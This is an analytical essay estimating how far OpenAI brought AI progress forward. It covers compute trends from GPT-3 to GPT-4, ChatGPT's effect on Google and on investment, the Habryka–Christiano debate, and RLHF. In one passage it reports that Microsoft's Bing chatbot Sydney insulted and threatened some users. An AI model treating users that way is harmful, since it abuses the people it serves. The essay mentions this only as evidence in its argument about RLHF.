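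DeepSeek could have started work on R1 either before or after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The 130 days between the two releases would be too short to build a model like R1 from nothing, but DeepSeek built it on V3, an ordinary language model it released in December 2024. Epoch estimates that V3 took $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and R1 $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ in total, so the reasoning stage added little computing. Meta had needed only 78 days to copy GPT-3. If DeepSeek was already well on its way before o1-preview, OpenAI brought reasoning models forward by little more than the lag. If o1-preview gave DeepSeek the idea, OpenAI could have brought them forward by much more.

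Some errors make the lag look too long. A rival's model counts as having caught up only once someone has tested it, and testers reach some models late or never. Outside companies that host open models sometimes run them with small faults, which lowers the models' scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems, which may raise its own models' scores. Rivals also sometimes had different goals. Cloutier and colleagues say that while OpenAI and Google traded first place on reasoning tests, Anthropic concentrated on making Claude good at programming.

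Omitting *S* is probably the largest of these errors for GPT-4, since faults in testing are unlikely to account for many months of a one-year lag. The o1 lag is short enough that a missing test or a different benchmark can change it by half.

### What short leads in 2026 measure

Lead times have fallen partly because companies release models more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading developers released a new frontier model every 213 days on average in the GPT-4 period, every 120 days in the o1 period, and every 51 days since late 2025. When companies release small improvements often, each model leads for less time, even if the gap between the companies is the same as before.

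OpenAI now has close rivals. Its GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead in April 2026 with a score of 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 161.0 47 days later. If OpenAI had closed that spring, customers would probably have waited weeks, or at most a few months, for an equally good model.

OpenAI's short leads show how easily others could replace it in 2026, but not how easily they could have done so in 2018, when it built the first GPT model and had not yet persuaded anyone that scaling up such models was worth the money. The rivals that now catch up within weeks were partly shaped by what OpenAI did in between. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Google changed course after GPT-3, and DeepSeek matched a kind of model that OpenAI had released first. If OpenAI's example created its own competition, we would see short leads today even if OpenAI had a large effect on history.

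OpenAI's leads would also have been short if it had made little difference, because cheaper chips and growing investment would have drawn several companies into the field anyway. To tell which explanation is right, we need evidence from before those rivals started competing that shows whether GPT-3 was well ahead of the field's trend or roughly on schedule.

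## How far GPT-3 stood above the trend in training compute

Since about 2010, the compute used to train leading AI models has grown by a fairly steady factor each year, so it follows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart. A model above the line used an amount of compute that the field would normally have reached only later, so its height above the line can be converted into time ahead of the trend.

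Suppose the trend multiplies training compute by *g* each year. If a model uses *C* operations when the trend stands at *C\**, it is early by

$$E = \frac{\ln(C/C^*)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

With *g* at 4.5, a model that uses twice as much compute as the trend is five and a half months early, one that uses 4.5 times as much is a year early, and one that uses ten times as much is 18 months early. *E* equals the counterfactual advance only if, without OpenAI, somebody else would have reached each level of compute exactly when the trend did.

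### GPT-3 against Google's Meena

The simplest way to exclude OpenAI's own models from the trend is to start the line at the largest language model a rival had published before GPT-3. That was Meena, a chatbot Google announced on 28 January 2020. Epoch AI lists Meena at $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and GPT-3 at $3.1 \times 10^{23}$, which is 2.8 times as much. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, an increase of that size takes a little over eight months. OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May, four months after Meena, so GPT-3 was about four months early.

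The formula gives the same answer. By late May the line from Meena had risen to about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$, and

$$12 \times \frac{\ln(3.1/1.8)}{\ln 4.5} \approx 4.3\ \text{months}$$

The growth rate of 4.5 is the midpoint of the four-to-five range that Epoch AI recommended in a 2024 analysis, and newer figures are close to it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold yearly growth for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4 for all notable models since 2010. A model counts as notable if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used or the best of its time on a recognised benchmark.

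The data behind all of these rates include GPT-3 and later models. A forecaster in early 2020 would have had only the earlier data, which allow a much wider range of growth rates. The table below shows how the choice of rate changes the comparison with Meena. "Frontier" in its first column means the ten largest models by compute at the time of release, except in the row for language models since 2020, which uses the top five.

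| Models | Data from | Yearly growth | GPT-3 early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, before GPT-3 | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 | 7 months |
| Frontier models, after growth slowed | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 5 months |
| Notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.4 | 4 months |
| Frontier language models | 2020 to November 2026 | 5 | 4 months |
| Frontier models, before GPT-3 | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 | 2 months |
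| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 2 months |

The last rate is the least suitable. Epoch AI attributes it to language models catching up with the rest of AI, where developers were already using far more compute. Growth in training compute for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release, though the 90% interval for the date of the slowdown runs from April 2019 to December 2021.

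### Where the line starts

The choice of starting model can change the estimate by years, while the growth rate changes it by a few months. The next table compares starting models at a growth rate of 4.5.

| Line starts at | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 was |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, Google's language model | October 2019 | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 11 months early |
| Meena, Google's chatbot | January 2020 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 4 months early |
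| AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player | October 2019 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 1 month early |
| GNMT, Google's translation system | September 2016 | $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ | 13 months *late* |

Meena is the natural baseline for GPT-3 because it held the training compute record among rival language models, but a record-holder is by definition unusual. Meena was itself about six months early when measured against T5-11B, which is more than GPT-3 was against Meena. We should therefore expect almost any new record to be a few months early.

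OpenAI's work also influenced Meena, which *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) calls "GPT-inspired". If Google would not have built Meena without OpenAI's first two GPT models, the trend line should start at an earlier, smaller model, and GPT-3 would look further ahead of it.

Estimates of past systems' training compute also change. Rahman and colleagues counted two DeepMind systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as the first above $10^{23}$ FLOP. A trend line drawn from those systems would make GPT-3 almost two years late. In the more recent table, Epoch AI puts both below $10^{21}$ FLOP. The two systems had also distorted the estimated growth rate in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, where frontier compute since 2018 grew by a factor of 3.3 a year with them included and 4.2 without them.

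### Cottier's 11 months

Cottier tried to avoid depending on a single model, so he combined three estimates of when experts would have expected something like GPT-3, based on the trends just before its release.

For the first estimate, he took several trend lines for training compute and noted when each reached GPT-3's level. The weighted average of these dates was June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3. The lines mostly describe the average important model, and the largest model is expected to use more compute than that, so he gave this estimate a weight of only 30%.

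He corrected for that in his second answer. He saw that language models often used about ten times the trend's training compute. Meena used 11 times the trend, and a Google translation model from 2014 used about 18 times. He thought GNMT, at over 300 times, was too extreme to shape anyone's expectations. So he looked for the date when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was late July 2020, two months after GPT-3's release. He thought this was closer to what he wanted to know and gave it half the weight.

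The remaining 20% went to the AI safety researcher's remark that GPT-3 had moved other labs about a year early. The sum is

$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 10.9\ \text{months}$$

This gives the 11 months, or an expected date of April 2021. Cottier's 90% interval is 5 to 17 months, and we can reproduce that too. Each answer has an interval of roughly ten months either way, and if their errors are independent, the interval for the weighted average is

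$$\sqrt{(0.3 \times 10)^2 + (0.5 \times 10)^2 + (0.2 \times 10)^2} \approx 6\ \text{months either way}$$

He also gives the interval as dates, from October 2020 to October 2022. The "2022" is probably a mistake, since 17 months after May 2020 is October 2021.

The average trend contributes 7.5 of the 11 months, even though Cottier trusted it less than the July 2020 answer and gave it a low weight. If it is removed and the other two weights are scaled up to compensate, the estimate falls to about five months. That is close to the four months from the comparison with Meena, but the two estimates aren't independent, because Cottier concluded that a tenfold excess was normal partly because of Meena.

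The interval is too narrow, as Cottier acknowledged, because two of the answers use the same data and are likely to be wrong together. A bigger problem is that those two answers contradict each other. The interval for the average trend begins in August 2021, after the interval for the corrected trend has ended in May 2021. Averaging them gives April 2021, which is outside the average trend's interval and near the end of the corrected trend's. If instead one of the three answers is right and the weights are the chances of each, the 90% interval runs from about six months late to 31 months early.

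The researcher's remark doesn't belong in the sum either, because it was a judgement about how far GPT-3 had moved other labs, while the sum is about when people expected such a model. Cottier acknowledged that the remark wasn't a direct claim about expectations. But his six-month speed-up for DeepMind and Google is adjusted from the 11 months, so he used an opinion about the speed-up as part of the evidence for it. The remark adds only 2.4 months to the total, and leaving it out gives about the same answer, between 10 and 11 months.

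Cottier's data also suggest that GPT-3 was less exceptional than "11 months early" implies. By his readings, the average training compute for language models was roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in May 2020, and GPT-3 used about 14 times that much. Four months earlier, Meena had been almost as far above the trend.

### GPT-4 against its rivals

The same calculation works for GPT-4, but its compute is less certain because OpenAI kept the figure secret. Epoch AI estimates it at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The obvious rival to compare it with is Google's PaLM, which came out in April 2022 and used $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. GPT-4 used 8.4 times as much, which is 17 months of growth at 4.5-fold a year. GPT-4 came out 11 months after PaLM, so it was about six months ahead of the trend. With growth rates between fourfold and sixfold a year, the lead is three to seven months.

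If we start the line at GPT-3 instead, the lead disappears. Growth of 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 reaches $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI made a similar check with growth rates of four and five and got $1 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{25}$, on either side of the actual figure. It offered this as evidence that the trend is reliable, which is reasonable for forecasting the size of future models. But the check is no use for estimating OpenAI's effect, because a company that keeps up its own earlier pace will always appear to be on trend.

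The result for GPT-4 depends on a few uncertain estimates. If GPT-4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, almost the whole lead disappears. The same table lists an earlier Google model, FLAN 137B, at $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in September 2021, and a line drawn from that model puts GPT-4 less than a month early. But that entry is doubtful because the table lists LaMDA, a closely related Google model, with less than a fifth as much compute.

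Google's later models allow a rough check on whether GPT-4 and ChatGPT sped up the growth of its training compute. Google's compute record grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from Meena to PaLM, and by a factor of six a year from PaLM to Gemini Ultra, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023 at $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At the earlier pace, Google would have reached Gemini Ultra's compute in May 2024, five months later than it did. OpenAI may have caused the faster growth, but with only three models, a twofold error in a single estimate could account for it. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration at Google DeepMind using a longer series of models and found no decisive evidence.

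### More compute and better methods

Developers can also improve a model by training it more cleverly, so a lead in compute can be longer or shorter than the lead in ability. GPT-3 is itself an example of compute badly spent. The compute for a model like this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it trains on). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

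$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

In March 2022, DeepMind published new scaling laws that favoured smaller models and more text. Cottier used them to calculate that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, should predict text as well as GPT-3 with only $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, slightly less than Google had used for Meena. Google therefore had enough compute to produce a model of GPT-3's standard in January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3. But it did not know how to use the compute this well, and it had no plan to collect that much text.

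Better methods also shorten the time a rival would need to catch up. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. If better methods supplied the other third at a steady rate, a year of progress was equivalent to about a 9.5-fold increase in compute, because $4.5^{1.5} \approx 9.5$. GPT-3's lead over the line from Meena then shrinks from four months to between one and two months, assuming that both models used equally good methods. Gemini 1.5 Pro shows how much methods could improve in a year. According to Epoch AI, it was trained with $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about a quarter less than GPT-4, yet it scored higher on the capabilities index.

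The method also does not count OpenAI's ideas that needed little compute. GPT-2 used less than a third of the training compute that GNMT had used two and a half years earlier, so on this measure it was far behind the trend. Yet its results encouraged OpenAI to build GPT-3.

### Whether another lab would have jumped

A model that is ahead of the trend shows that its developer spent more than usual, but not what other developers were about to do. Cottier attributed OpenAI's lead mainly to its willingness to spend, and AlphaStar supports this explanation. DeepMind published AlphaStar, which plays a video game, seven months before GPT-3 and used a third as much compute to train it. A rival could therefore already use compute on this scale, and GPT-3 was unusual because OpenAI used it to train a model to predict text.

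We cannot infer from the trend in past spending when Google or DeepMind would have made the same choice. Google had gone far above the average with GNMT in 2016 and again with Meena, so it might well have made another large jump in 2020 or 2021. Or it might have kept using its chips for translation and games for several more years.

Rivals' later models give mixed evidence on whether GPT-3 was more than four months early. The line from Meena reaches GPT-3's compute in early October 2020. In Epoch AI's table, no rival published a model trained with that much compute until August 2021, ten months later, even though all of them had seen GPT-3. That suggests the line was too optimistic and GPT-3 was more than four months early. But part of the delay was only in publishing, since DeepMind already had Gopher by December 2020. And PaLM, which came out in April 2022, was only about a month behind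 the line.

The trend before GPT-3 predicted quite well how much training compute the largest rival model would use almost two years later. But Gopher and PaLM both came after GPT-3, and without its example DeepMind and Google might have used far less compute than the trend predicted, so the match doesn't show that the field was heading there anyway.

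## What the ChatGPT launch changed: product dates and investment

By autumn 2022, Google had a working chatbot and PaLM, a model trained with eight times as much compute as GPT-3, but it restricted public access to both. OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November, and Google and Microsoft were soon racing to release their own chatbots. Comparisons of training compute don't capture this effect, because ChatGPT ran on a model much like those OpenAI was already selling to developers. People have instead tried to estimate it by asking when a rival would have released a chatbot anyway, or by guessing how much money ChatGPT drew into AI and how far that money brought progress forward.

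### When Google would have launched

Google's chatbot was LaMDA, which became famous in 2022 when a Google engineer said he thought it was sentient. Google had released a restricted version in May 2022, in an app called AI Test Kitchen. In the April 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint, Pichai described LaMDA as an early version of ChatGPT.

Pichai gave several reasons why Google went no further. It had no complete version trained with RLHF, and the version he saw was too toxic to release. He also thought Google had set a higher bar than OpenAI because it was used to measuring search quality strictly. Finally, he suspected that OpenAI had seen a signal that Google missed. OpenAI was working with GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, and the improvement from one GPT model to the next was probably easier to see in programming than in ordinary language.

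His two estimates are far apart. "Maybe a few months" after ChatGPT means roughly March 2023, while nine months means the end of August. (He didn't say what he was counting the nine months from, but ChatGPT's release is the natural reading.)

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to the public on 21 March, after 111 days. Fortune (2023) described Bard as a response to ChatGPT when it was announced. By the time Bard opened to the public, according to a New York Times report cited in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, Google managers had declared a "code red" and Pichai had moved several teams to speed up work on AI. The 111 days are therefore only the observed lag, and an estimate of how far OpenAI brought chatbots forward must also add the time by which ChatGPT sped up Google.

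We can use this to check Pichai's answers against each other. If Google would otherwise have launched after nine months, ChatGPT sped it up by a little over five. The answer of three or four months would mean that ChatGPT hardly sped Google up at all, which is hard to believe of a company that had declared an emergency. Nine months is more plausible, and also less flattering to Google. Pichai gave the shorter answer on stage in October 2025, just after his host reminded the audience that Google led the field until OpenAI overtook it.

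Even nine months may be too short. According to NDTV, Pichai told the same audience that ChatGPT's launch had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". He also said that people would not have been okay with Google releasing its chatbot in the state it was in. If ChatGPT made the public more tolerant of chatbots with obvious faults, then without it Google would have had to fix more of LaMDA's faults before launching and would have had less reason to hurry.

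On the other hand, Google might not have been first. Pichai compared ChatGPT to YouTube, which appeared while Google was building its own video search, and said consumer internet companies should expect such surprises. One candidate was Character.AI, a startup founded by two engineers who had worked on LaMDA. It had already opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, but they mostly played fictional characters and famous people, so it is unclear whether they would have had the same effect on investors as ChatGPT.

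Pichai's answers both keep the rest of OpenAI's history, including GPT-3, but leave out its next product, GPT-4. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT, and Christiano expected it to have much the same effect on public awareness. If OpenAI had skipped only ChatGPT, the public would therefore have discovered language models at most about 15 weeks later. Google's date would matter only if OpenAI had released no popular chatbot at all.

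### The $10 billion guess

In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities about as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano thought this was far too high. Many things affect investment in AI, and he listed the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the release of GPT-3 among them. He argued that if each were credited with an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than investment actually varies. He asked Habryka how much total AI investment there was and how much it could have varied.

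Habryka answered with a chain of guesses:

- Total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion of it in startups and other new organisations and the rest inside companies like Google and Microsoft.
- The total could easily differ by 50% from one year to another, which is $100–250 billion.
- About half of that variation depends on which products take off, which is $50–125 billion.
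- ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of this last amount to be worth $10 billion, and he thought that was about right for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He was probably happy to accept $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. He also withdrew part of his objection, because separate influences don't add up the way he had implied. If they are independent, the squares of their sizes add up, so a hundred influences that each move investment by $10 billion up or down typically move the total by only $100 billion ($100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$).

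Another commenter doubted that total investment would be so high. He calculated that if four big companies invested $50 billion apiece, each could hire and equip about 55,000 people, when it employed only 100,000 to 200,000 in all. He guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them, which would make ChatGPT's $10 billion an increase of 20%, not 2–5%.

### From money to weeks

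Christiano thought that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His estimate of one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT launch also includes effects other than increased investment.

Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks starts from the same $10 billion. He thought this money would do three to five times as much to hasten AGI as most AI investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build AGI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. Soon afterwards, when analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. He did not say whether he meant raising the investment to $15 billion or the time to 12–24 weeks.

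Neither man showed how he got from dollars to weeks, but a simple formula reproduces their answers fairly well. It needs an elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of progress for each 1% change in an input such as money. If investment is higher by a fraction *x* for *D* years and the elasticity is $\varepsilon$, then

$$A = D\left[(1+x)^{\varepsilon} - 1\right]\ \text{years}$$

If investment rises by 3% and the elasticity is 0.5, progress is about 1.5% faster. The field then gains 1.5% of a year, or a little over five days, in one year and about four weeks in five years.

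| Extra input | Elasticity | Lasts | AGI earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5 | 1 year | 0.8 weeks |
| 3% | 0.5 | 5 years | 3.9 weeks |
| 3% | 0.2 | 5 years | 1.5 weeks |
| 3% | 1 | 5 years | 7.8 weeks |
| 12% (3% with a fourfold multiplier) | 0.5 | 1 year | 3 weeks |
| 12% (3% with a fourfold multiplier) | 0.5 | 5 years | 15 weeks |
| 20% ($10 billion out of $50 billion) | 0.5 | 1 year | 5 weeks |

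The elasticity of 0.5 is an assumption. It means that doubling the money makes progress 41% faster. The elasticity is lower if talented researchers are the bottleneck.

With a multiplier of 0.5, Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks corresponds to an increase in investment that lasts one and a half to two years. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks corresponds to an increase that lasts about two and a half to five years, with a multiplier of four. The estimates therefore differ in how long the extra investment lasts and how much of it goes towards AGI.

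The multiplier is the easier of the two to examine. Habryka started from a guess, which he called random, that a dollar spent on AGI research hastens AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. But some existing investment already goes to AGI research, which raises the average effect of the existing dollars. Even if all the new money went to AGI research, it could be five times as effective as the average existing dollar only if no more than 11% of existing investment also went to AGI research. For a multiplier of three, that share could be no more than 26%.

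Those limits were plausible for 2023, especially with a total as broad as Habryka's. Even in 2026, Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute. But their share has been growing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. The multiplier falls as more of the average dollar goes to such companies. It is therefore doubtful that a multiplier of four could last five years.

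There is also a limit on how far earlier investment can bring AGI forward. Christiano said it would make more sense to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment 15 weeks later, then ChatGPT moved the rush forward by 15 weeks, and AGI cannot come earlier by more than that as a result. The top of Habryka's original range is already at this limit. A higher estimate requires arguing that GPT-4 would have caused a smaller rush if ChatGPT had not come first. That could be true, since GPT-4 reached an audience that ChatGPT had already built.

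Christiano thought the arrival of more people in the field was probably more important than the change in timing. Habryka was more worried that having Microsoft and Google in the race would make AI much harder to regulate, and he considered both companies less careful than the labs then in the lead.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

The argument had begun with RLHF, which Habryka believed was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact and argued that nobody else was about to introduce it. He wrote that a year and a half after GPT-3 (actually two and a half years), no other laboratory working on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he did not count because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

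Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to reach and built for conversation, when the public did not know how good language models had become. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had almost the same effect. His evidence was two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022, text-davinci-002, which was tuned without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, which was tuned with it. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement. Users in the thread disagreed about how ChatGPT compared with these models. One had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the first day. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying.

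A test of sorts came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka took up this guess and concluded that the next best method gave a product that no company could sell. Others in the thread answered that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. They pointed out that it often repeated itself, which neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA did, although both lacked RLHF. One suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that a company deciding whether to launch cares mostly about the bad ones.

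Pichai's account, given three years later, supports that suggestion. Google had a capable chatbot, and he said the things holding it back included toxic answers and the lack of a complete version trained with RLHF. This is better evidence for Habryka's view than Sydney is, because Google had strong reason to find an alternative to RLHF and had not found one by the end of 2022. But it doesn't show that Google would have taken long to add RLHF.

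Christiano said that RLHF was always going to happen once it mattered commercially, and that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done it or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also worked at OpenAI and cared about safety. He wanted to see RLHF teams elsewhere that owed nothing to Christiano's work. DeepMind comes close, because it had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF by September 2022, but one of Sparrow's authors, Irving, had led OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models.

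No laboratory in the record developed the method for chatbots independently of OpenAI, so it is hard to say how long that would have taken. The LessWrong commenter's estimate of three to seven years depends partly on the view that it would have taken a long time. Christiano's own guess was far smaller. In a footnote added later to his essay, he wrote that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The percentage is, as he said, a wild guess, but the arithmetic is sound, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

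### What companies have spent since

We can now compare the $10 billion with nearly four years of spending figures. The best series covers the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their capital spending as $97 billion in 2020, $131 billion in 2021 and $159 billion in 2022, so it was growing by 28% a year before ChatGPT could have affected it. The table compares later spending with what it would have been if that growth had continued, and if spending had stayed at its 2022 level. The 2026 figure includes analysts' forecasts.

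| Year | Capital spending | If 28% growth had continued | Difference from that trend | Difference from the 2022 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | $204 billion | −$50 billion | −$5 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $261 billion | −$20 billion | +$82 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $334 billion | +$82 billion | +$257 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion | $427 billion | +$350 billion | +$618 billion |

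Capital spending fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT's launch. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* calls the decline at Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the world, unprecedented. Any investment that ChatGPT had attracted by the end of 2023 is not visible in these totals.

Within those flat budgets, however, companies must have been spending more on AI chips and less on other things. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter by new AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. ChatGPT probably explains part of the surge, but so does the H100, a much faster chip that Nvidia had announced in March 2022.

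Habryka's guess of $10 billion is about 6% of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2023. Nobody could detect an effect of that size in a total that was $50 billion below its earlier trend. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 may not support the guess, because Pichai recalled that the companies had probably made their deal a couple of months before ChatGPT came out, in which case the launch did not cause it. Christiano also thought that OpenAI's other products, such as GPT-4 and DALL-E, accounted for much of the company's value.

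Habryka's $10 billion estimate of ChatGPT's effect on investment looks small next to later spending. From 2023 to 2026 the hyperscalers will have spent about $360 billion more than the earlier trend implied, or $950 billion more than if they had stayed at the 2022 level. If ChatGPT caused even a tenth of this, it added $36–95 billion. Investment aimed at AGI has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion, about the same as Habryka's estimate, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

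The formula, though, uses the percentage increase in investment. For ChatGPT to have kept investment 3% higher from 2023 to 2026, the launch would have to account for about $46 billion of the hyperscalers' spending over those four years. That is between 5% and 13% of their spending above the baseline, depending on which baseline we use. This seems believable for a product as famous as ChatGPT, so an effect that lasts several years is at least as reasonable as one that fades after the first. If the effect did last, the extra money alone would bring frontier AI forward by about three weeks by the end of 2026, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and no multiplier.

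Not all of the excess investment can be credited to ChatGPT, though much commentary comes close to doing so. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch, when "AI fever took hold". The timing is right, but much else happened after November 2022. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* starts its trend at GPT-4 instead, and finds growth of about 70% a year. The two launches were only 15 weeks apart, too close together for their effects to be separated using annual budgets.

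The later spending also has causes of its own. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026. By then these companies were responding to each other and to customers who wanted more AI than the companies could supply. According to Silicon Canals, they reason that having too much computing power would merely be expensive, while having too little could be disastrous if AI turns out to matter as much as they expect. Once several companies think this way, each one's spending gives the others a reason to spend more. ChatGPT may have set this off, as Habryka believed, but if the companies were ready to behave like this, some other product could have done so a few months later.

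Capital spending is also a rough measure of investment in AI, because it includes warehouses and ordinary computing. The research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of this spending would go to AI in 2026, and the share was presumably much lower in 2022. Spending on AI has therefore probably grown faster since ChatGPT's launch than the table suggests, but this doesn't show what caused the growth.

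### OpenAI's own forecasters

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the release, such as its date, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect "acceleration risk". The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model, uses this term for three dangers: racing that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and faster AI timelines.

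The forecasters predicted that acceleration would be lower if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish how much lower. The document doesn't name the concrete indicators OpenAI asked about, so we can't convert the forecasts into weeks or even tell how much they concerned timelines rather than safety standards. OpenAI called the method "still experimental".

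It added that recent launches had shown that keeping publicity quiet has limited effect, especially when a product gives the public easy access to something new. It didn't name ChatGPT, but the description fits, since OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with little publicity and it spread anyway. This somewhat supports Christiano's view that the public was bound to learn about language models soon after anyone offered a good one in a convenient form.

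OpenAI said that concern about acceleration was one reason it spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. It did not wait the further six months, and the document doesn't explain why. Fear of losing its lead would have been a weak reason not to wait, at least in hindsight, because a release in mid-September 2023 would still have come more than five months before Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic might also have taken longer without GPT-4 to compete against.

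## Reasoning from people and organisations

To estimate the effect of the whole company, we have to guess what OpenAI's researchers would have done if it had never hired them. This differs from estimating the effect of holding GPT-4 back for six more months, since OpenAI would still have had its researchers, money and plans. Estimates that start from OpenAI's share of the field's researchers usually come out in months. The LessWrong commenter who arrived at three to seven years asked instead who else would have taken the same risks.

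### Counting researchers

Suppose that OpenAI employed 15% of frontier AI researchers for seven years, roughly the time from its founding to ChatGPT. Suppose also that the elasticity of progress to researchers is 0.4, so doubling their number makes progress 32% faster. These numbers are made up to show how the method works. Nobody who has estimated OpenAI's effect seems to have published a count of frontier researchers or a measured elasticity.

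Without OpenAI's people, the field keeps 85% of its researchers and moves at $0.85^{0.4}$, or about 94%, of its actual speed. The work of seven years then takes 5.6 months longer. In general, if a share *s* of the researchers is missing throughout a period that really lasted *D* years, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, then

$$A = D\left[(1-s)^{-\varepsilon} - 1\right]\ \text{years}$$

This is the earlier formula for extra investment in another form, since taking away 15% of the researchers undoes an increase of 18%.

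Most of OpenAI's people would presumably have worked on AI somewhere else. If three quarters of them had done the same work at other laboratories, the field would have lost only 3.75% of its researchers, and the estimated delay would fall to 1.3 months. The table shows how much the estimate changes with other made-up inputs.

| OpenAI's share of researchers | Elasticity | Delay if none would have worked elsewhere | Delay if three quarters would have |
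|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 months | 0.4 months |
| 15% | 0.2 | 2.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 15% | 0.4 | 5.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 15% | 1 | 14.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 30% | 0.4 | 12.9 months | 2.7 months |
| 30% | 1 | 36 months | 6.8 months |

It is hard to get a delay of several years from this method. The delay reaches three years only in the last row, which assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress and that nobody from OpenAI would have worked elsewhere. With an elasticity of 0.4, OpenAI would need to have employed 59% of the field to produce the same delay.

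Christiano used a version of this argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to defend safety researchers against the charge of speeding up AI. He expected them to contribute only a small part of progress because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they are not trying to accelerate it, and adding people brings diminishing returns. He added that the details of a case can overturn this expectation. Of his three reasons, only diminishing returns clearly applies to OpenAI as a whole, which was trying hard to build more capable models.

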